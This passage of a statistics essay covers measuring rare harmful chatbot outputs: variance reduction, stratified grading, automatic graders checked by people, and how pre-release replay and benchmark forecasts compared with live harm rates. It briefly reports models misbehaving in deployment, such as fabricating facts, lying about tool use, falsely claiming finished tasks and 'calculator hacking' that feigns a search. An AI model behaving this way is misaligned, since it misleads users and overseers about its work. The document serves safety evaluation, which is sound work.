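The ceiling on variance reduction can still be high when requests are unstable, because it depends on how high the risk is, and a prompt that fails half the time is both unstable and very risky. Larsen's copyright requests drew full compliance 46% of the time, and if live harm came from prompts like those, a good predictor could remove nearly half of the variance or more. However, Larsen's requests came from benchmarks of plainly harmful behaviour, so they are weak evidence about a live service where most prompts are harmless.

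A developer can estimate the maximum share of variance that predictions made from the prompt could remove. It would take the old model's known harmful turns, replay each prompt 100 times, and calculate the average share of harmful replies, leaving out the original reply because the developer selected the turn for being harmful. With 26 harmful turns, roughly the number of self-harm cases in the GPT-5.4 sample, this takes 2,600 replies, compared with millions for scoring every prompt in a test. If the average were 3%, no prediction made from the prompt could remove more than about 3% of the variance for that model. The estimate would be rough with so few turns, and it would depend on how faithfully the replay reproduces the live product, but it could keep the developer from building an elaborate predictor for a negligible gain.

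### Why repeated turns raise the ceiling for user scores

The same formula applies to a score for each user, and there *q* is the user's average risk per turn. With one graded turn per user, the ceiling is simply the correlation *r* between two turns from the same user, or 2% in the earlier example. It rises when the developer grades more turns from each user, because chance in individual replies averages out while differences between users remain. A perfect user score then removes a share

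$$\frac{m\,r}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

of the variance. With *r* = 0.02 this is 17% for ten turns per user and 67% for a hundred.

These gains mostly offset the precision lost by grading repeated turns from the same users. With a hundred turns per user, perfect adjustment would reduce the standard error from 42 to 24 per 100,000, about what the developer would have had without adjustment if every turn had come from a different user. Grading turns from more users would also reduce the standard error, without any prediction. When an early release has few users, however, this may not be possible, and a user score is then more useful than the single-turn ceiling suggests.

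### False alarms when events are few

The calculations so far assume that the analyst already knows the right adjustment. Fitting it to a handful of harmful turns creates a separate problem, which two 2026 simulation studies from medical statistics examine. Neither is about AI, but both simulate randomised trials with a yes-or-no outcome and few events.

Lee, Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes*, simulated trials of 250 people in which 2.5% of the placebo group had the event. With no treatment effect, a trial had about six events in total, as many as the running example produces with 10,000 turns per arm. To estimate the effect by standardisation, they fitted a logistic regression with the treatment and six covariates, used it to predict everyone's outcome with and without the treatment, and averaged the difference.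 They gave the regression the correct form and covariates that strongly affected risk.

Each simulation was repeated 10,000 times. In trials with no treatment effect, the adjusted comparison gave false positives 11.8% of the time with two standard ways of calculating the standard error, against a nominal 5%. The unadjusted comparison gave 5.3%. Adjustment did not improve precision either, since the adjusted estimates had a slightly larger spread (0.0207, compared with 0.0201 without adjustment).

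Results improved as the treatment caused more events. The table shows how much adjustment changed the variance and how often a 95% confidence interval missed the true effect. When the true effect is zero, a miss is a false positive.

| True effect, percentage points | Expected events | Change in variance | Missed, standard method | Missed, leave-one-out method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | +6% | 11.8% | 5.5% |
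| 2.5 | 9 | −5% | 8.9% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 13 | −12% | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| 15 | 25 | −18% | 6.4% | 5.2% |

The false positives come from overfitting. The regression estimated eight coefficients from about six events, so it could fit accidents of the sample as well as real risks. In a chatbot test, all six harmful turns might happen to come from new accounts using the service late at night. A regression with enough covariates would fit that coincidence and appear to predict the harmful turns well. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the errors that remain after fitting, and overfitting makes both too small. In Lee and colleagues' trials with no effect, the standard error averaged 0.0171 when the true figure was 0.0207.

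The leave-one-out method predicts each person's outcome from a regression fitted to everyone else. A person's own event therefore doesn't influence their prediction, which makes the remaining errors more realistic. This corrects the standard error but leaves the estimate unchanged. With six events, an analyst using this method would have had a valid confidence interval but still no reason to adjust.

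A gain in precision does not guarantee a valid test. Lee and colleagues also simulated trials of 50 people with an event rate of 25%. Adjustment reduced the variance by about 12%, but the standard methods gave false positives in 17–18% of trials where the treatment had no effect.

*Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods in trials of 30 to 150 people, with only two yes-or-no covariates. The outcome was common, at 20% in the control group, but a trial of 30 people had only about six events when the treatment had no effect. Several adjusted methods gave too many false positives at that size. Most had false-positive rates close to 5% by 120 people, or about 24 events.

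The bootstrap, which estimates the standard error by repeatedly resampling the data, erred in opposite directions in the two studies. It was too cautious in Lee and colleagues' trials with six events, where the false positive rate was 3.6%, but it produced clearly too many false positives in Schnuerch and colleagues' trials of 30 people. It is therefore not a safe default for small numbers of harmful turns.

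Lee and colleagues explain that when events are rare, the effective sample size is closer to the number of events than to the number of people. On that reasoning, 20,000 graded turns with six harmful ones would be a small sample for fitting a regression. A test large enough to detect the doubling would have about 71 harmful turns and should avoid the worst of these problems if it uses few covariates.

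### Safer choices

The simplest precaution is to use fewer covariates. Zhu and colleagues simulated trials with event rates between about 2% and 10%, and found that adjusting for weak covariates brought little or no gain and sometimes a small loss. With 15 covariates and six groups of about 30 people, roughly half of their regressions failed to produce an estimate. Such failures can be caused by separation, which occurs when some combination of covariates perfectly divides events from non-events, making the best-fitting coefficients infinite. Firth's method, a form of logistic regression that penalises extreme coefficients, still produces an estimate in these cases. In Schnuerch and colleagues' smallest trials, it kept false positives well below 5%, but it had low power and shrank estimates of real effects towards zero.

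A developer can avoid most of this by combining its risk signals into a single score before the test. It should check the score on data not used to train it, because checking a model on its own training data usually makes it look better than it is, especially when events are rare (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2023, *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias...*).

Leaving out one case at a time overcorrects when the aim is to measure explained variation. With five events among 20 cases, leaving out an event lowers the event rate in the remaining data from 25% to 21%, so the model predicts a lower risk for the case that had the event. Geroldinger and colleagues recommend splitting the data into fifths or leaving out pairs of one event and one non-event. Lee and colleagues used leave-one-out for a different purpose, to estimate a standard error, and it performed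 well.

Adjusting with a single score still requires estimating a slope. In the 1% example, 10,000 turns from the old model contain about 100 risky prompts, and on average 1.8 of them get a harmful reply. In about 16% of tests, no risky prompt gets a harmful reply, and the fitted slope is roughly zero. In about 11%, four or more get one, and the slope is more than twice its correct value, so the adjustment adds noise. If the developer instead estimates the slope from 700,000 of the old model's earlier turns, those turns include about 126 harmful replies to risky prompts, and the slope's standard error is about 9% of its value. Fixing this slope before the test also prevents overfitting, because the test's own outcomes don't influence the adjustment.

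The developer can use an exact method for the significance test. If the arms have equal numbers of independent turns and the models are equally safe, each harmful turn is equally likely to have come from either arm. Six harmful turns from the new model and none from the old one would give a two-sided p-value of 0.03. A split of seven to one would give 0.07, which is not significant at the 5% level.

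The Suissa–Shuster test considers every possible event rate that both groups could share and uses the one that makes the observed difference least surprising. In simulations by Schnuerch and colleagues, its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, but it had the lowest power of the ten methods, partly because it ignores covariates.

A randomisation test can include a covariate and allow for repeated turns from the same user. The developer keeps every user's outcomes and risk score fixed, randomly reassigns users to arms several thousand times, and recalculates the adjusted difference each time. The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the change of model affects no user's outcomes, the test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however few harmful turns there are. With only six harmful turns, though, it will usually miss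 a doubling of the harmful-output rate.

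## Using offline scores to choose which live outputs are graded

A test with only six harmful turns needs more of them, but grading replies at random finds only one per 5,000 when the rate is 20 per 100,000. Developers often have plenty of live traffic but can grade only a little of it. They can then use per-prompt predictions to choose which replies to grade. If 1% of prompts produce 90% of the harm, choosing replies this way cuts the variance of the estimated rate to about a sixth, while using the same predictions as a covariate reduces it by only 1.6%.

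### Grading risky prompts more often

The method is stratified sampling. The developer scores every live prompt and splits the prompts into groups, or strata, by predicted risk. It grades a random sample from each group, taking a larger share of the risky prompts, and then weights each group's harm rate by the group's share of traffic. With two groups, the estimate for one arm is

$$\hat R = W_{\text{risky}}\,\frac{h_{\text{risky}}}{n_{\text{risky}}} + W_{\text{rest}}\,\frac{h_{\text{rest}}}{n_{\text{rest}}}$$

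where *W* is the group's share of the arm's turns, *n* is the number of turns graded and *h* is the number labelled harmful. Suppose the developer spends 2,300 of its 10,000 gradings on the risky 1% and finds 41 harmful replies, and finds none in the other 7,700. The estimate is 0.01 × 41/2,300, or 17.8 per 100,000. Grading extra risky prompts does not inflate it, because the risky group still counts for only 1% of the total.

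If *q* is the true harm rate in a group, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) = \sum_k \frac{W_k^2\,q_k(1-q_k)}{n_k}$$

The variance of the estimated harm rate is smallest when each group's number of gradings is proportional to *W*√(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *W* is the group's share of outputs and *q* is its harm rate. This rule is called Neyman allocation. In the example, the harm rate is 1.8% for risky prompts and about 2 per 100,000 for the rest. *W*√(*q*(1 − *q*)) is therefore 0.00133 for the risky group and 0.00445 for the rest, so the risky group should get 23% of the gradings.

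| Share of 10,000 gradings spent on risky prompts | Harmful turns found, on average | Standard error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, their share of traffic | 2 | 14.0 |
| 5% | 9 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 18 | 6.3 |
| 23% | 42 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 90 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 162 | 14.1 |

Purely random grading has a standard error of 14.1. Giving the risky group exactly its 1% share lowers this only to 14.0, the same 1.6% cut in variance that covariate adjustment gives. Both methods correct only for chance variation in the number of risky prompts in the sample.

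Most of the noise comes from chance variation in how the model answers risky prompts. No adjustment can remove this variation, but grading more of the answers averages it out. Random grading covers only about 100 risky prompts, too few to measure their harm rate well. Grading 2,300 cuts the variance of that estimate by a factor of about 23 and leaves 7,700 gradings, which is enough for the rest of the traffic.

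The last row of the table shows that finding more harmful turns does not necessarily improve precision. Giving 90% of the gradings to risky prompts finds about 80 times as many harmful turns as random grading does, but the result is no more precise. A developer would get this split by sampling prompts in direct proportion to a well-calibrated estimate of their risk. For rare harms, it is best to sample prompts roughly in proportion to the square root of their risk. The risky prompts here are about 890 times as dangerous as the others, so the best split is to grade them about 30 times as often.

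If the new model doubles every prompt's risk, the estimated difference between arms has a standard error of 10 per 100,000 with 10,000 stratified gradings per arm, compared with 24 per 100,000 with random grading. For 80% power, the test needs about 20,000 stratified gradings per arm instead of 118,000 random ones. But stratified grading uses more traffic, because it takes about 450,000 live turns per arm to supply enough risky prompts. These figures assume that turns are independent, which may not be true if a few users send most of the risky prompts.

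### Conditions for an unbiased estimate

The developer must know each turn's chance of selection, and that chance must never be zero. If nobody grades the low-risk prompts, the estimate leaves out a tenth of the old model's harm and possibly much more of the new model's.

The developer should also assign each reply to a group based on its prompt, before anyone grades the reply, and use the same rule in both arms. The same prompt then has the same chance of selection whichever model answered it. Different rules would not cause bias if the weights were correct, but any mistake in the weights could then look like an effect of the new model.

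The main restriction on covariates doesn't apply to a score used this way, so the score can use prompts from any point in a conversation. Suppose the new model's replies lead users to make riskier requests, so that risky prompts make up 1.2% of arm B and 1% of arm A. Each arm's estimate uses its own share of risky prompts, so the increase counts as part of the effect. Using one pooled share for both arms would leave that part out.

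Pooling the harm rates themselves would be worse. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest that pools rates this way to save labels. The system estimates the share of items at each score level that belong to a given category once for the whole platform, then applies those shares to every experiment. This is reasonable when an experiment changes which posts people see, because the posts stay the same, but a new language model changes the reply to the same prompt. If both arms received identical prompts and shared the same harm rates, the estimated effect would be zero, so the developer has to grade replies from both models.

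### Evidence from content moderation

Pinterest also uses risk scores to choose what to label. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. The system samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant that keeps low-scoring posts in the sample. Compared with sampling by views alone, this raised the share of violating posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times in three policy areas.

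In their simulation, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than proportional sampling did. Proportional sampling worked well there because the scores were much less extreme than the true risks, averaging 0.8 for violating posts and 0.2 for harmless ones. A developer whose scores are calibrated probabilities should sample in proportion to their square roots instead.

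Dobi and colleagues also made the simulated score worse at separating violating posts from harmless ones. The interval widened by up to 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

Stratified sampling can also help with more common harms. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) estimates the share of toxic comments in a dataset where 4.1% are toxic. Estimating that share to within 20% of its true value takes 2,247 labels if comments are sampled at random from the whole dataset, but only a few hundred if they are first grouped using a classifier.

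### When the score misses a risk

Most of the remaining problems come from the low-risk group. With 7,700 gradings there, one harmful reply adds 13 per 100,000 to the estimate, while one in the risky group adds 0.4. In about 86% of tests, the low-risk sample contains no harmful replies. The usual formula then uses zero as that group's rate and gives a standard error of about 2.8, half the true figure. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which studies a related method that adaptively chooses which items to label, reports severe undercoverage on a rare-event dataset, meaning that the method's confidence intervals missed the true value far too often.

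An exact confidence limit shows the uncertainty about the low-risk group more accurately. Finding no harm in 7,700 replies rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 39 per 100,000. The developer can tighten this limit for the old model by using months of earlier gradings. The new model has no such record, and it may fail on prompts that were scored as safe.

If all of the new model's extra 20 harmful turns per 100,000 came from low-risk prompts, the estimate would still be unbiased. With 23% of gradings on risky prompts, the new model's rate would have a standard error of 17, slightly better than the 20 from random grading. With 90% on risky prompts, it would be 47. A moderate split therefore loses little precision even if the score misses the new failures entirely.

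Research on rare model behaviour can help a developer find such failures before the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies the principle of stratified grading to many replies to one prompt. Its method samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weights each reply by how likely the real model was to write it. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for a risk near 1 in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and shifts sampling effort towards the most informative partial replies as they are being written.

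Neither method can replace live grading, since a developer can't serve a deliberately unsafe model to users and neither method measures which prompts users send. But a developer could use them to estimate the new model's risk on last month's prompts and set the groups based on those estimates. The developer would still have to score each prompt exactly as the user worded it, because rewording can change the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised one model's chance of a harmful reply to a request about xenophobia from about one in a million to 19%.

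These searches can also find nothing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that importance sampling, the technique behind the first of these methods, is likely to fail if it cannot find any example of the behaviour. Randomly grading low-risk prompts is the only protection against harms that nobody has thought to look for.

### People checking an automatic grader

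The developer can also run a cheap automatic grader on every live turn and have people label a small random sample. The automatic grader reads the reply, so the ceiling on covariates does not apply to it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the correction described earlier for per-prompt predictions, and it works for automatic labels too. The estimate for an arm is

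$$\hat R = \lambda\,\bar f_{\text{all}} + (\bar Y_{\text{sample}} - \lambda\,\bar f_{\text{sample}})$$

where *f* is the automatic label and *Y* the human one. With λ = 1, this is the automatic grader's rate on all traffic plus its average error on the turns that people checked. If it reports 118 per 100,000 overall, and in the human sample its rate is 98 per 100,000 too high, the estimate is 20. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, which makes the result essentially never worse than human labels alone. The automatic label is a control variate here, and its average over all traffic is the known average.

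In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) tested the same idea, which they call Control Variates Evaluation. They used an AI judge's preferences to reduce the number of human votes needed to estimate how often people prefer one chatbot's answer to another's. The measured reduction closely matched ρ², the squared correlation between the human and AI preferences.

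| Automatic judge | Human labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Human labels saved, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| Skywork-8B, a small reward model | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B after fine-tuning on human votes | 24.8% | 12.6% |

GPT-4's preferences gave clearly biased win rates when used alone, but the bias was negligible after correction. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned each judge without any answers from the chatbot they were testing, so the gain held for a model the judge had not seen. That is encouraging for a new release, although harmful outputs are much rarer than preferences between two chatbots.

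Combining the correction with stratified sampling can further reduce the number of human ratings needed. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Fisch, Maynez and colleagues divided document summaries into ten groups by automatic score. With 300 human ratings, their method was about as precise as ordinary sampling with 600.

Most of a gain like this probably comes from the sampling. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of sampling from that of linear correction, using preference data and 19 question-answering systems. Once they had sampled from ten score groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only 1–5% more. Allocating human labels unequally among the groups had a larger effect, which ranged across the 19 systems from a 50% reduction in error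 to a 72% increase. The largest increase occurred because one group's scores were almost all close to 1, so it received 5 human labels instead of 25, although people approved only 77% of its answers.

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling. The outcomes they study are common, so their advice does not apply to rare harms, where proportional sampling gains only 1.6% in the running example. But their worst case is a good reason not to trust a score that rates a group as almost perfectly safe.

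### Grader error at low rates

An automatic grader that would be excellent for common outcomes can be nearly useless for rare ones. Suppose it detects 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the old model produces 20 harmful replies per 100,000, the grader flags about 118 replies, 18 correctly and 100 wrongly. If the new model produces 40, the grader flags about 136, so the measured rate rises by only 15% when the true rate doubles.

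| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Measured rates for true rates of 20 and 40 | Measured increase | Human-label variance removed by the best λ, old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,018 and 1,036 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 118 and 136 | 15% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 28 and 46 | 64% | 58% |
| 0 | 18 and 36 | 100% | 90% |

The last column assumes that the automatic grader labels enough traffic for its average to be almost exact. For rare harms, the share of variance removed is roughly the detection rate times the share of flags that are correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only 15% of the flags on the old model's outputs are correct, and the best λ is also about 0.15. Using λ = 1 would multiply the variance by about five.

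The false alarms cancel in the absolute difference, which is 18, close to the true 20. But if the new model's style lowered the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.08%, its measured rate would be 116, and the doubling would look like a slight improvement.

The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, works backwards from the measured rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{r - f}$$

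where *r* is the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. For the old model, (0.00118 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) gives 20 per 100,000 again. People have to label a sample to estimate *r* and *f*, and for rare harms *f* must be extremely accurate. Even 10,000 human labels on harmless replies would leave a standard error of about 32 per 100,000 in *f*, more than the whole effect of the new model.

Using one estimate of *r* and *f* for both models reduces the number of labels needed, but it assumes that the grader is equally accurate on each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the result can be reversed when this assumption is wrong. Fiedler measured judges by *r* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In this case,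 the harder of the paper's two main ones, a comparison with shared error rates gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. People therefore need to label replies from both arms.

People can grade replies efficiently by treating the automatic flag as a stratum and reading a much larger share of flagged replies than of unflagged ones. Suppose each arm has a million turns, with about 1,180 flags for the old model and 1,360 for the new one. People check 300 flags from each arm and confirm, on average, 46 and 79. Scaling up to all the flags gives confirmed rates of 18 and 36 per 100,000 turns, so the doubling is visible again. With only 600 human labels, the difference of 18 has a standard error of about 4.4.

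Checking flagged replies corrects false alarms but doesn't measure the harm the grader missed. If the grader caught only 45% of the new model's harmful replies because they were subtler, both models would have a confirmed rate of 18 per 100,000 turns, and the test would show no increase. The grader would miss another 22 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, and people reading 1,000 random unflagged replies would probably find none of them.

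The prompt score also helps in choosing which unflagged replies to grade. If 90% of the unflagged harmful replies come from the riskiest 1% of prompts, a sample of 1,000 unflagged replies to those prompts would contain about 20 harmful ones. Grading a smaller random sample of the other unflagged replies, weighted by their share of traffic, keeps the estimate unbiased.

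## Deployed models: how well pre-release scores matched production rates

A poor prompt score can leave the result unbiased if it only guides sampling, but a benchmark score used to predict live harm is useful only if it tracks the live rate. The best evidence on whether it does comes from the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, who compared several kinds of forecast with the rates they later measured in ChatGPT. Replay forecasts were more accurate than benchmark forecasts, mainly when a harm's rate had changed a lot, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same.

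### Three forecasts for each harm

The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions. Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour concern harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice on self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The same graders labelled both the replayed and the live replies.

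The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay system more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live outcomes, so they could not have fit the new forecasts to those outcomes. However, a developer would not have had the April forecasts when deciding whether to launch.

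They compared three predictors:

- **Replay.** The new model answers prompts from the previous model's traffic, and the share of harmful replies is the forecast.
- **Benchmark.** OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real conversations that earlier models handled badly. A formula converts the new model's score on them into a live rate.
- **Previous rate.** The forecast is simply the live rate of the model before.

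The conversion formula is a straight line on logarithmic scales, fitted separately for each category:

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where *x* is the benchmark score and *q* the live rate. Williams and colleagues estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's score. Three points are very few for a line with two unknowns. The benchmark also covers only nine of the 20 categories, all of them content harms.

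### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

A developer first wants to know whether a new model will make a harm more or less common. In 27 comparisons, covering nine categories and three model changes, replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 and the benchmark in 16. Among the 13 comparisons where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was correct in 12 and the benchmark in 7.

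Three of the benchmark's six misses among those large changes were in extremism. None of the four models gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the benchmark predicted no change each time, while the live rate moved between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 turns. In the ten large changes outside extremism, replay was right nine times and the benchmark seven.

The two methods disagreed in only eight of the 27 comparisons, and replay was right in six of those eight. If both methods were equally likely to be right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time. Some of the 27 comparisons are also close to meaningless as tests because the rate barely changed, such as self-harm going from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000.

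The benchmark's record also depends on when OpenAI measured the scores. In the figures that Williams and colleagues used, the share of unsafe answers to hate prompts rose from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 5.7% for GPT-5.4. This correctly predicted an increase in the live rate, which more than doubled. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.2 a score of 7.3% on those prompts, which would have predicted a decrease. GPT-5.2's score for sexual content involving minors also rose, from 0.9% to 5.2%, moving from below GPT-5.4's 3.4% to above it. With the later scores, the benchmark would have been right in 14 of 27 comparisons, and in 5 of the 13 large ones. OpenAI warns that scores for older models may vary slightly between system cards because it retests their latest versions, but these differences are large enough to reverse the prediction in both categories.

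### No stable exchange rate between benchmark and live harm

Sexual content is the clearest case of a benchmark score and the production rate moving in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe answers on the benchmark fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the production rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns. Replay also wrongly forecast a fall, from 56.2 to 37.8.

Anyone who wants to use past releases to set θ, the multiplier in a CUPED-style adjustment, needs the ratio between changes in the benchmark score and changes in live harm to be fairly constant. The published rates for two categories give these ratios:

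| Category | Change of model | Benchmark score, percentage points | Live rate per 100,000 | Live change per benchmark point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | +4.2 | +26.6 | 6.3 |
| Hate | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | −13.8 | −20.2 | 1.5 |
| Hate | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | +3.6 | +21.2 | 5.9 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | +1.2 | −16.4 | −13.7 |
| Sexual content | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | −2.7 | +35.7 | −13.2 |
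| Sexual content | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | +2.8 | +21.5 | 7.7 |

Hate is one of the benchmark's better categories because the direction of change was right all three times. But applying the first ratio to the next release would have forecast a fall of 87 per 100,000, which is impossible because the live rate was only 38.

For sexual content, the ratio changes sign. Among the three earlier models, those with worse benchmark scores had lower live rates, so the fitted line sloped downwards. GPT-5.4 scored worse than GPT-5.2, so the formula predicted that the live rate would fall from 88.7 to 53.9, but it rose to 110.2.

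### How close were the forecast rates?

The table shows all three forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns, in the nine categories that have a benchmark. The previous rates differ slightly from the raw figures because Williams and colleagues added half a case to each count, which keeps forecasts above zero.

| Category | Previous rate | Replay | Benchmark | Actual live rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
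| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

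Replay came closest to the live rate in six of the nine cases. The benchmark's worst forecasts were in categories where GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers. A score of zero on a small set of prompts is consistent with a wide range of live rates, but the formula converted it into a very low predicted rate.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that replay's median error across all the releases was a factor of 1.5. At a true rate of 10, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. In the running example, the rate doubles from 20 to 40 per 100,000, so a typical replay error is not much smaller than the effect the A/B test is meant to detect.

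To test the forecasts formally, Williams and colleagues scored each one by how surprising it made the live result. If a forecast rate is *p* and *K* of *N* live turns prove harmful, the loss is

$$-\left[\frac{K}{N}\log p + \left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)\log(1-p)\right]$$

and a lower loss is better. For each pair of methods, they took the difference in loss in every category and averaged it. They then calculated how often the average would favour replay at least as strongly if the sign of each difference were random. The comparison changed as they revised the forecasts and corrected mistakes:

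| Version of the analysis | Replay against previous rate | Replay against benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts from before the team saw outcomes | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The team made both corrections after seeing the live outcomes. One fixed a programming error that had weakened the benchmark's forecasts. The other fixed a copying error in the previous rate for fabricated facts, which had been recorded as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had made replay look better by comparison. Because of the timing of the corrections, Williams and colleagues say replay's final advantage over the benchmark should not count as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05. The only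 replay forecasts made before launch did not convincingly beat either alternative.

The p-value makes the comparison with the previous rate look clearer than it is, because the loss gives most weight to common misbehaviour. Two categories of dishonesty dominate the total, and their effects nearly cancel. Replay's estimate was far too low for fabricated facts (127 per 100,000, against a live rate of 322) but almost exactly right for lying about tools (198, against a live rate of 207 and a previous rate of 65). On the 11 content harms alone, replay and the previous rate performed about equally well.

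Replay had a smaller error than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. The previous rate is hard to beat as a forecast when rates barely change, and nobody knows before the release which categories will change little.

Replay's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Replay forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the previous rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

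Calculator hacking is also the best argument for replay. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and no benchmark could have measured it because nobody had thought of it. Williams and colleagues later found it by running their automated search for new misbehaviour on a replay of GPT-5.1, so the same search would have found it before release. This is only one success, and the misbehaviour was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

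### Why a correlation of 0.91 says little about change

Over 60 pairs of category and release, replay's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the live rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is this high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the live rates ran from 2.2 per 100,000 for remarks about being tested to 322 for fabricated facts. Any method that captures such differences, for example that models invent facts more often than they praise extremists, will get a high correlation.

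In the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, replay's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the live rates. The rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, have almost the same correlation, 0.87.

An A/B test measures the difference between two models in one category, so forecasts of change should be compared with actual changes. Dividing both the forecasts and the live rates for GPT-5.4 by GPT-5.2's rates removes the differences between categories. The correlation then falls to about 0.4, or to about 0.7 with calculator hacking excluded.

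The benchmark does contain some information of this kind. In the 23 of 27 comparisons where both scores were above zero, the correlation between changes in the score and changes in the live rate is about 0.6 on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 0.5 for replay. Live rates moved much less than scores did, and a doubled benchmark score went with a rise of roughly 25% in live harm. These results are a rough guide at best, because they come from three changes of model and two of GPT-5.2's scores later shifted a lot. They do suggest that much of replay's advantage on large changes came from extremism, where the benchmark was too easy to register anything.

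None of these correlations is the ρ that determines how much noise a covariate removes from an A/B test.

### Prompts chosen because a model failed on them

A model's live harm rate is an average over everything people ask, weighted by how often they ask it, whereas a benchmark of hard prompts averages over a different mixture. If a new model handles notorious requests better but is slightly more permissive with ordinary romantic fiction, its benchmark score improves while its live rate rises. Something like this might explain the sexual content result, though Williams and colleagues do not say what caused it.

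Selecting prompts because an old model failed on them also biases comparisons. Some of those failures would have been due to chance, so a new model with the same risk of failing on each prompt as the old one would fail on fewer prompts and appear to have improved. This bias should matter most when a developer compares a new model with the one whose failures supplied the prompts.

Small prompt sets also give coarse scores. OpenAI has published extremism scores of 100%, 98.1%, 94.3% and 92.5% safe for various models, which match 0, 1, 3 and 4 unsafe answers out of 53. If the set does have 53 prompts, a perfect score is still consistent with an unsafe rate of up to about 5.5%, at 95% confidence.

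### Models that recognise a test

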